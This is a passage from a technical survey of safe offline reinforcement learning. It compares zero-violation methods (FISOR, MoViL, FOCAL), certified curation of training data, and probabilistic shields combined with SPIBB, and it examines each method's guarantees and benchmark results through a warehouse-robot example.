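| Task | Cost of imitating all the data | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 106 | 20 |
| Ant | 175 | 20 |
| Hopper | 131 | 20 |
| Walker2d | 10 | 20 |
| CarGoal1 | 22 | 25 |
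| PointGoal2 | 77 | 25 |

Imitation stayed within the budget on only two of the 15 tasks, Walker2d and CarGoal1. The Walker2d result may be a fluke, because it comes from a single training run. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* reports a cost of about 62 for imitation on the same task.

These results bear out Xu and colleagues' warning that staying close to the data can conflict with a cost budget.

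### From a budget to zero violations

In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that a limit on average cost is the wrong goal for safety-critical tasks, because any budget above zero permits some violations. They also think a good budget is hard to choose. When they trained earlier methods on three tasks with three different budgets, a smaller budget sometimes led to a higher measured cost. They attribute much of the instability to training the policy, its value estimates and the penalty on cost together, which lets errors in one spread to the others.

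Setting the budget to zero in an existing method doesn't work well. Estimated costs always contain small errors, so the estimate for the always-Slow policy might be 0.001 instead of zero, and a strict test would reject it. The problem also has no solution in infeasible states, where a violation is unavoidable, so the learner needs a different objective there.

Zheng and colleagues therefore use V_h, the lowest the robot can keep the peak value of the danger measure h from a given state onward. The idea comes from reachability analysis, a branch of control theory. V_h can be well below zero in a feasible state, so a small error need not change whether the state is classified as feasible.

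#### How FISOR works

Their method, FISOR (Feasibility-guided Safe Offline RL), first finds the states from which the robot can still avoid a violation. It maximises reward there, and elsewhere it tries to keep the violation small. The steps are:

1. For every recorded transition, compute (1 − γ)h(s) + γ max{h(s), V_h(s′)} and fit an estimate Q_h(s, a) to the results.
2. Set V_h(s) close to the lowest Q_h among the actions recorded in similar states. This avoids guesses about actions that nobody has tried. Repeat both steps until the estimates settle.
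3. Separately, estimate the reward that each action leads to.
4. Give each recorded action a weight, and train a policy to imitate the actions in proportion to their weights.
5. At deployment, draw 16 candidate actions from the policy and take the one with the lowest Q_h.

The weight in step 4 is

$$w(s,a) = \begin{cases} e^{\alpha_1 A_r(s,a)} & \text{if } V_h(s)\le 0 \text{ and } Q_h(s,a)\le 0\\ 0 & \text{if } V_h(s)\le 0 \text{ and } Q_h(s,a)> 0\\ e^{-\alpha_2 A_h(s,a)} & \text{if } V_h(s)> 0\end{cases}$$

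where A_r is the action's advantage in reward, A_h is its disadvantage in safety, and α₁ and α₂ control how strongly each affects the weight.

Suppose the warehouse robot is approaching a person and can still brake, swerve or drive on. Braking and swerving keep it in the feasible region, so their weights depend on reward, and the policy favours whichever delivers the parcel sooner. Driving on gets a weight of zero. If the robot is already moving too fast to avoid entering the half-metre zone, reward no longer affects the weights, and the policy favours the action that limits the intrusion most.

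The policy is a diffusion model, a network that starts with random noise and turns it into an action over several steps. It can represent very different choices in the same state, such as swerving left or right, without averaging them into driving straight ahead.

#### Results, and a problem with randomness

Zheng and colleagues tested FISOR, which is designed to avoid all violations, on 26 DSRL tasks with tighter cost limits than the benchmark's own, 10 for the navigation and speed-limit tasks and 5 for the rest. It was the only method in their comparison whose average cost stayed within the limit on every task. But its measured cost was above zero on 19 of the 26 tasks, and on one pushing task it averaged 8.9 per episode. Zheng and colleagues still counted these results as safe because the costs were within the limits.

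When Zheng and colleagues removed FISOR's instruction for infeasible states, the cost rose from 2.6 to 46 on one button-pressing task and from 3.3 to 55 on one goal task. This suggests that the robots often start in, or later enter, states that FISOR classifies as infeasible.

When FISOR used ordinary cost estimates to find the feasible region, its policies became much more cautious, and the reward on a simulated driving task fell from 0.73 to −0.33. Replacing its diffusion model with a simpler policy raised the cost on all six navigation tasks tested.

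The paper's theorems cover an idealised problem. They give the formula for the weights when the value estimates are exact, and show that weighted imitation can reproduce the resulting policy. They don't bound the cost of a policy trained on a finite dataset.

FISOR's definition of safety also becomes less strict when outcomes are random. In the version of h that *Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* takes from Zheng and colleagues, safe states have a value of −1 and unsafe states a value of 25. Treat each warehouse route as a single action with a probability p of ending in an unsafe state. Step 1 fits an average over the recorded outcomes, so the estimate is

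$$Q_h = -1 + 26\gamma p$$

With γ = 0.99, this is 4.1 for Fast and −0.49 for Detour. FISOR correctly rejects Fast but accepts Detour, even though 2% of Detour trips visit an unsafe state. In this example, it accepts any action whose risk is below about 3.9%. Giving unsafe states a value above 25 would lower the tolerated risk, but a few bad outcomes in the records would then rule out more actions.

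### Zero-violation methods in 2026

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, criticise FISOR's use of discounting. It shrinks the effect of distant violations, and the point where the learned value crosses zero need not be the true edge of the feasible region. Their method, MoViL, avoids discounted values and finds the region by elimination:

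$$K_{k+1} = \{s \in K_k : \text{some action leads back into } K_k \text{ with certainty}\}$$

The first set, K₀, contains every state that is currently safe. K₁ contains the states from which the robot can stay safe for one more step, K₂ for two, and so on. If a robot is three steps from an unavoidable collision, its state is in K₀, K₁ and K₂ but not in K₃.

In each round, MoViL trains a classifier on recorded data. A transition is a positive example if it involved no violation and ended in a state kept in the previous round. The method keeps a state if the estimated probability of a positive outcome there is at least 0.1. It also keeps every state that was followed by enough safe steps in the data, because a wrongly removed state can't be restored and may cause other states to be removed too.

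The deployed policy imitates the 20% of low-cost trajectories with the highest returns. For each action the policy proposes, a separate network estimates the chance that the robot will stay in the safe region. The robot executes the action if the estimate is at least 0.99. Otherwise, it considers ten candidate actions and takes the one with the lowest predicted cost, even if the estimate for that action is below 0.99.

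#### What Wang and Zhang prove and measure

One theorem states that the exact sets shrink towards the set of states from which a robot can stay safe forever. Another, on learning from data, assumes that outcomes are deterministic and that the classifiers' errors are small in every state. With the threshold at 0.1, no classifier may overestimate the probability by 0.1 or more anywhere in the remaining region. Under these conditions, the learned region contains no infeasible states and includes every region where the recorded behaviour had a high enough chance of staying safe.

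An operator can't check the condition on errors without knowing the true answer. The theorem also covers only the learned region, not the policy, which relies on the separate scoring network and sometimes executes actions that failed the test. Even the threshold of 0.99 leaves some risk if outcomes are random. If each action independently had a 1% chance of causing a violation, the chance of at least one violation in 100 steps would be about 63%.

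Wang and Zhang checked the learned region on a problem with a known answer, in which a car moving at constant speed has to steer around a circular obstacle. They trained on 200,000 transitions and compared the results with a numerical solution.

| Method | Unsafe states classified as safe | Safe states classified as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 0.42% | 0.62% |
| FISOR | 0.00% | 5.52% |
| A method that knows the car's dynamics | 0.21% | 0.91% |

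MoViL was the most accurate overall and trained in about 1/65 of the time taken by the method that knows the dynamics. But all of FISOR's mistakes were on the cautious side, so it did best if the only concern is avoiding the obstacle.

MoViL stayed within a cost limit of 10 on all 17 DSRL tasks tested. Its average cost per episode was about 0.4 on the running and circling tasks and 0.3 on the driving tasks, and it earned more reward than FISOR on both groups. The tests did not include the navigation tasks, where the earlier methods had performed worst because of randomness.

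In the same comparison, FISOR exceeds the limit on one driving task, with a cost of 12.6. Zheng and colleagues had reported about 1.25 for that task. When two tests of the same method differ this much, small differences between methods are hard to interpret.

#### A faster policy

*Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* keeps FISOR's division into feasible and infeasible states but changes how the policy learns. FISOR's exponential weights can magnify estimation errors. If α₁ is 1 and the estimate for one action is too high by 3, that action gets about 20 times the weight it should. The new method, FOCAL, instead nudges each recorded action toward higher estimated reward or, in infeasible states, lower estimated violation.

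The paper proves that the variance of a training update grows exponentially with errors under the exponential scheme, but only linearly with the variance of the errors under FOCAL. It also bounds how far the nudge can move an action from the recorded one. These results concern the stability of training and don't bound the policy's cost at deployment.

FOCAL generates an action in one pass through its network, whereas a diffusion model needs several. In one test, FOCAL took 1.4 seconds to run 1,000 steps, compared with about 18 for FISOR. FOCAL met the limits on all 26 tasks and earned clearly more reward than FISOR on the navigation, speed-limit, running and circling tasks. On the driving tasks, its reward was about the same, but its cost was nearly three times as high.

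On one navigation task, CarGoal2, the method counts as safe on average even though one of its three policies failed. The mean cost score over three training runs was 0.65, with a standard deviation of 1.10. Because costs can't be negative, one run must have scored about 1.9 and the other two close to zero. The policy from that run had nearly twice the permitted cost, and an operator, who would deploy only one policy, could get that one.

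| Method | Tasks tested | Tasks within the limit | Tasks with measured cost above zero | Highest average cost on any task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 26 | 26 | 19 | 8.9 (limit 10) |
| FOCAL | 26 | 26 | 16 | 9.1 (limit 10) |
| MoViL | 17 | 17 | 12 | 1.1 (limit 10) |

The figures for each method come from its own paper, and the sets of tasks differ. None of the three methods achieved zero measured cost throughout, even though zero is their goal. *Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* acknowledges that DSRL's scores measure average cost, not whether a policy was safe in every state.

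#### Data without unsafe examples

All three methods use recorded violations to learn which states are unsafe. If a careful driver produced the data and never had an accident, h is −1 in every record and FISOR classifies every recorded state as feasible. MoViL has the same problem, because no round eliminates any state. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* addresses such datasets by using a model to generate costs. Those costs can't be checked against the records, which contain no violations, so some knowledge of which states are unsafe has to come from outside the dataset.

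### Certifying the training data

Every method above needs a cost for each recorded step, but people may not be able to write a cost function they trust. A supervisor may still be able to say which of two short clips looks safer, or whether a whole episode went over budget. Haroon and Fleming's method, certified safety curation, uses only these two kinds of judgement to select trajectories for a policy to imitate.

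It works as follows:

1. Train a network on pairs of clips so that it gives higher scores to states from the safer one, and rank all trajectories by their average score.
2. Draw 200 trajectories at random from the whole dataset and ask, for each, whether it exceeded the budget.
3. Take the top 15% of the ranking and use the labels that fall within it to test whether more than a quarter of this group is unsafe.
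4. If the group passes, extend it further down the ranking and test again, until a test fails or the group reaches 70% of the data.
5. Certify the largest group that passed and train a policy to imitate it. If even the first group failed, report that no certificate is possible and use a cautious selection without one.

With α = 0.25 and δ = 0.1, the procedure has at most a 10% chance of certifying a group in which more than 25% of the trajectories are unsafe. This bound holds for any ranking, because the 200 labels are a random sample that the network wasn't trained on, but a poor ranking leads to more refusals.

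About 30 of the 200 labels fall in the top 15%, and the test allows at most four of those 30 to be unsafe. This is demanding, because a group with a true unsafe share of 15%, well below the limit, passes only about half the time.

The guarantee limits false certificates to 10% of all attempts, but it does not limit the chance that a given certificate is wrong. On the Ant task, the procedure issued a certificate in fewer than 1% of repeated draws, and all of those certificates were wrong, which is consistent with the guarantee. Haroon and Fleming therefore recommend reporting the estimated chance of certification next to the certificate.

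#### A certified dataset and an unsafe policy

The certificate covers only the training data, so a policy trained on that data can still exceed the budget. Suppose the warehouse counts every trip with an unsafe visit as over budget. In a training set of only Fast trips, 20% of trips are unsafe, so the set can qualify for a certificate at α = 0.25. A policy that imitates this data always takes Fast and averages 0.2 unsafe visits per trip, four times the budget. The certificate also doesn't limit how bad the unsafe trajectories are.

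In the experiments, the policies' average cost was within the budget on 12 of 15 tasks. The procedure issued certificates on only four of them: HalfCheetah, Walker2d, CarGoal1 and PointGoal1. The measured cost is the only evidence for the other eight successes. Imitating only trajectories within the budget also succeeded on 12 of 15 tasks, but it needs a label for every trajectory instead of 200 labels.

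The three failures had different causes. On PointButton2 and PointCircle2, policies trained to imitate only trajectories within the cost budget still exceeded it, so selecting better data may not help. On Swimmer, only 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, but the policy's average cost was 59 against a budget of 20.

Whether the procedure issues a certificate depends strongly on α. It never issued one at α = 0.05, but at α = 0.40 it did for eight of the nine tasks that Haroon and Fleming studied in detail. A certificate at α = 0.40 is weak assurance, because up to 40% of the selection may be unsafe.

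#### Whole trajectories or single actions

Haroon and Fleming select whole trajectories because weighting single actions failed in their tests. Even with the true cost of every step, a policy trained on exponentially weighted actions reached a cost of 235 on HalfCheetah and 169 on Ant. They explain that avoiding a hazard often takes a sequence of actions, and weighting each step separately breaks up that sequence. But their comparison leaves out FISOR, which also weights single actions and had no measured cost on either task in Zheng and colleagues' tests. The failure may therefore come from how the weights are computed.

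The selected trajectories can also help other methods. Haroon and Fleming retrained the Constrained Decision Transformer on them for the four certified tasks, and all 36 runs stayed within the budget. When trained on all the data, it had exceeded the budget by nearly 50% on the two navigation tasks among the four. On selections made with α = 0.40, it exceeded the budget at least once on every navigation task, probably because a method that targets high returns favors the remaining dangerous trajectories.

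Without the comparisons between clips, a classifier trained on just the 200 yes-or-no labels produced safe policies on 11 of the 15 tasks, only one fewer than the full method. But this approach uses all the labels for training, which leaves none for the certificate.

Haroon and Fleming also computed a confidence bound on the finished policies' average cost, the quantity that a cost budget limits. On ten of the 15 tasks, the bound was within the budget for every training run. Computing this bound requires running the policy in test episodes, whereas the certificate for the data is available before any policy is trained.

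The benchmark's own cost function generated all the labels, so no person has yet made these judgements. When Haroon and Fleming added random errors to the labels, the selections became less accurate, but the procedure issued no false certificates. Human supervisors' mistakes may be less random. For instance, they may overlook the same kind of near miss every time.

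## 2026: adding a limit on risk to the baseline guarantee

The zero-violation methods don't account for how well the old policy performed, and multi-objective SPIBB and WSAC limit danger only relative to a reference policy. In May 2026, Galesloot and colleagues combined a baseline guarantee with an absolute threshold on risk. They object that SPIBB assumes a safe baseline, so they add a shield that removes actions whose estimated risk is too high before SPIBB chooses among the rest.

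Shields were already common in online learning, but designers usually computed them from known transition probabilities. As far as Galesloot and colleagues know, nobody had computed a probabilistic shield from a limited dataset before.

### Computing the filter from the records

The operator labels some states as unsafe and others as targets, such as the delivery point in the warehouse. A trip succeeds if the robot reaches a target without entering an unsafe state first, and an action's risk is the chance that the trip fails. The method works as follows:

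1. Estimate the probability of every possible transition from the records, and put a confidence interval around it.
2. For every action, compute the lowest chance of success that the intervals allow, assuming that the robot takes the safest actions afterwards.
3. Remove every action whose chance of success is 1 − θ or lower, where θ is the risk threshold.
4. Remove the same actions from the baseline, and share their probability equally among the remaining actions.
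5. Run SPIBB on what remains, with the filtered baseline in place of the original.

If the problem has M possible transitions and N(s, a) records of an action, each interval extends from the estimate by

$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2N(s,a)}}$$

in both directions, within the limits of 0 and 1. All the intervals contain the true probabilities with probability at least 1 − δ. For step 2, the chance of success V is 1 in target states and 0 in unsafe states. Elsewhere it satisfies

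$$V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a), \qquad Q(s,a) = \min_{P}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

where the minimum runs over all transition probabilities within the intervals.

Suppose the records contain 1,000 visits to a junction with four aisles, each of which leads either to the delivery point or to an unsafe state. Let the whole problem have 800 possible transitions, with δ = 0.1 and θ = 0.2, and let SPIBB copy the baseline for actions with fewer than 20 records. (The figures leave out a small adjustment to the estimates, which would not change which aisles pass.)

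| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline's probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Records | 500 | 300 | 190 | 10 |
| Recorded share of unsafe outcomes | 2% | 5% | 20% | 0% |
| Highest risk within the interval | 12% | 18% | 36% | 70% |
| Estimated return | 1 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
| SPIBB | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Filtered baseline | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Shielded SPIBB | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

SPIBB alone sends the robot down C almost every time, because C has plenty of records and a high return. The shield removes C because it is dangerous, and D because ten records without an accident are too few to show that it is safe. SPIBB then chooses the better of A and B.

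The filter can also work with other algorithms. Galesloot and colleagues apply it to DUIPI, which penalises actions with uncertain values. They give the actions that the filter removes a value of minus infinity and start the search from the filtered baseline.

### What the guarantee covers

With probability at least 1 − δ, every action that passes the filter has a true risk of at most θ if the robot follows the safest course afterward. This guarantee applies to single actions, so it doesn't limit the risk of a policy that keeps choosing riskier actions from among those allowed.

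The theorem assumes that the unsafe states and targets are labeled correctly, and that the operator knows which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are. It also assumes that every state has at least one action that passes the threshold. If a state has none, the theorem doesn't cover it, and the algorithm allows the action with the lowest worst-case risk and any others within a margin κ of that risk. If the records are so sparse that every action looks certain to fail in the worst case, this rule allows all of them.

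Data requirements make this a real possibility. In the example with 800 transitions, the error margin is 0.70 for an action with ten records. With four records it exceeds 1, so the interval excludes no possible value. In three of the four test problems, SPIBB could change the probability of an action with as few as four records. With so few records, the filter relies almost entirely on the list of possible transitions. It can classify an action as safe if none of its possible outcomes leads to danger, but it can't distinguish a small risk from a large one.

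Galesloot and colleagues aim for improvement over the *filtered* baseline, in the problem that remains after the filter has removed actions, rather than over the original baseline, as in SPIBB. The original baseline may have earned more. In the warehouse with only Slow and Fast, a threshold of 0.1 removes Fast, whose risk is 0.2. The filtered baseline then always takes Slow and earns 5, so a new policy that earns 5 passes the comparison even though the original baseline earned 7.5.

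Like CPQ's filter, the shield also can't restrict Fast to one trip in four. It either removes Fast or allows it on every trip.

The argument for improvement also has a gap. Laroche and colleagues' proof requires that the baseline collected the records, but here the original baseline collected them and the new policy falls back on the filtered one. The proof doesn't directly apply wherever the filter changes the baseline, and Galesloot and colleagues don't supply another. Sharing the removed probability equally can make the problem worse. If an unrecorded action is allowed under the list of possible transitions, it gets the same extra probability as a well-recorded one, and SPIBB then copies the increase.

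### Risk that accumulates

Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge that, to keep the computation manageable, their shield accounts only for what can happen from the current state, not for past risk. Small risks can therefore add up over a run, as they can with MoViL's test of single actions, but the researchers don't calculate how large the total can get.

The following example is an independent calculation and does not come from Galesloot and colleagues. Suppose that an action is fatal 10% of the time and otherwise returns the robot to the same state, and that a completely safe exit is always available there. The threshold is 0.2, and the learner knows all the probabilities exactly. After surviving the action once, the robot can still leave safely, so the action's risk is 0.1 and it passes the filter. The same is true the second time and every time after that. If the robot takes the action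 ten times, the chance of a fatal outcome is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

which is more than three times the threshold. A learner may well do this. If each use earns 1, leaving earns 1 and a fatal outcome costs 1, then with γ = 0.95 repeating the action for as long as possible is worth about 6.2. More data wouldn't help, because the example has no estimation error.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that this is a general weakness of standard probabilistic shields. They tested a related type, which blocks an action if it raises the risk by more than a set margin. In a power-management problem with an overall risk limit of 0.01, that shield allowed every action, and an agent trained only for reward reached a bad state with probability 0.479. A shield that used the agent's history kept this probability to 0.010 while allowing 79%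 of its choices. However, these shields require known transition probabilities.

Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield can both enforce an overall limit between 0 and 1 in every problem and leave every safe policy unchanged. Suppose a robot arrives at one of two junctions with equal probability, each junction offers a fatal action, and the overall limit is 0.5. A policy meets the limit if it takes the fatal action at one junction but not at both. When the robot is at the first junction, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done at the second, so it must either block a policy that may be safe or allow one that may be unsafe.

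A way round this is to make the policy commit in advance. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give it a risk budget that it has to divide among the possible next states before it acts. At the two junctions, it could assign a budget of 1 to the first and 0 to the second, which averages 0.5. In the example of the repeated action, an initial budget of 0.2 works out as follows:

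| Use of the action | Budget before | Budget left after surviving |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | (0.2 − 0.1)/0.9 ≈ 0.111 |
| Second | 0.111 | (0.111 − 0.1)/0.9 ≈ 0.012 |
| Third | 0.012 | Not enough budget to take the action for certain |

The robot can take the action twice, with a total risk of 19%. After that, it must either leave or take the action again with only a small probability. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *ProSh* (2025) also attach a current safety level or risk budget to each state.

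Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build their shield from confidence intervals on sampled transitions, so that, with high confidence, the limit covers the whole run. The samples could in principle come from earlier recorded runs, but in their experiments a simulator supplied between 10 and 20,000 samples of every state–action pair, and the agent then learned online with the shield in place. With too few samples, the method sometimes couldn't construct a shield. It makes no comparison with a baseline, so it doesn't replace the baseline guarantee that SPIBB provides in the combination.

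### Four test problems

Galesloot and colleagues compared SPIBB and DUIPI with their shielded versions on four simulated problems. They set δ to 0.1 for the intervals and estimated the baseline from the data.

| Problem | States | Target | Unsafe states | Threshold θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random problems | 50 | A goal state | Five traps | 0.2 |
| Wet Chicken | 26 | The edge of the waterfall | Over the waterfall | 0.2 |
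| Frozen Lake | 64 | A goal square | Holes | 0.2 |
| Simplified Pacman | 117,649 | A corner of the maze | Collision with either of two ghosts | 0.01 |

They ran each experiment 1,000 times and reported the average return and the 1%-CVaR, here the average of the ten worst runs. With small datasets, the shielded versions generally did better on both measures, and the gain was usually larger in the worst runs. With large datasets, the shielded and unshielded versions performed about equally well. The clearest result was in Pacman, where the worst 1% of shielded runs beat the average unshielded run at every dataset size.

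The baselines left plenty of room for a filter to help, because half of their behaviour was random in three problems and 95% was random in Wet Chicken. The shielded versions also had information about which transitions are possible, which SPIBB doesn't use. Some of the gain may come from this information, and the experiments don't separate its effect from that of the estimated risks.

In Pacman, the theorem may have little to do with the gains. With about 470,000 state–action pairs, the interval formula needs at least 80,000 records of a single move to put the chance of a collision below 1%. A move that might end in a collision could therefore hardly ever pass on the basis of the data. Moves passed either because the list of possible transitions ruled out danger or because no move met the threshold and the fallback rule applied. The paper doesn't report how often the fallback rule applied.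 Choosing the least risky action may still be a good heuristic, but the theorem gives no guarantee for it.

More data sometimes made the filtered baseline worse. As the intervals narrowed, more actions passed the fixed threshold, including the baseline's poorer choices that had previously been filtered out. Galesloot and colleagues explain that they picked thresholds that worked well on small datasets, and that it is hard to find a threshold that suits all dataset sizes.

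### Safety inferred from returns

The experiments measure safety only indirectly, through average return. In all four problems, unsafe states have negative rewards and other states have rewards of zero or more, so a negative average return shows that a policy sometimes enters an unsafe state. Shielded policies had positive average returns in three problems. In the random problems, where many actions carry some risk of eventually leading to a trap, their returns started slightly below zero. The appendix repeats the return curves on a wider scale but doesn't include a count of visits to unsafe states.

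A policy can have a positive average return and still be unsafe. If the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and -1 for falling into a hole, a policy that reaches the goal on 60% of trips and falls into a hole on the other 40% has an average return of 0.2, ignoring discounting. Its risk is 0.4, twice the threshold of 0.2.

The safety requirement in Wet Chicken also stops applying too early. The boat must reach the edge of the waterfall without going over it first, but once it has, a fall on the next step doesn't count as a violation. Yet the boat earns the most reward by staying near the edge, where falls are most likely.

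In Frozen Lake, shielded policies trained on small datasets avoided the holes but didn't reach the goal, even though the requirement includes reaching it. This can happen because the filter only checks that each action leaves a good chance of success for a robot that acts safely afterwards. An action that keeps the robot where it is passes whenever the safest action there does, so a policy can wait indefinitely without breaking the rule.

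*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares two authors with this one, does count unsafe episodes. It uses the same kind of shield in online learning and updates it as data arrive. The final policies' risk was computed with a model checker, a program that calculates such probabilities from the true model. With a threshold of 5%, the average risk under the default settings was 8.3% in an aircraft collision-avoidance problem and between 0% and 4.5% in four others.

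The aircraft result doesn't contradict the offline theorem, because the default intervals in these tests carry no formal guarantee and the aircraft shield mostly used its fallback rule. Brorholt and colleagues found that cautious shields relied mainly on the fallback before the first update, at 1,000 episodes, because every action looked unsafe. In most problems, fallback use became rare after one or two updates, except with intervals of the kind used in the offline method, which sometimes remained too wide.
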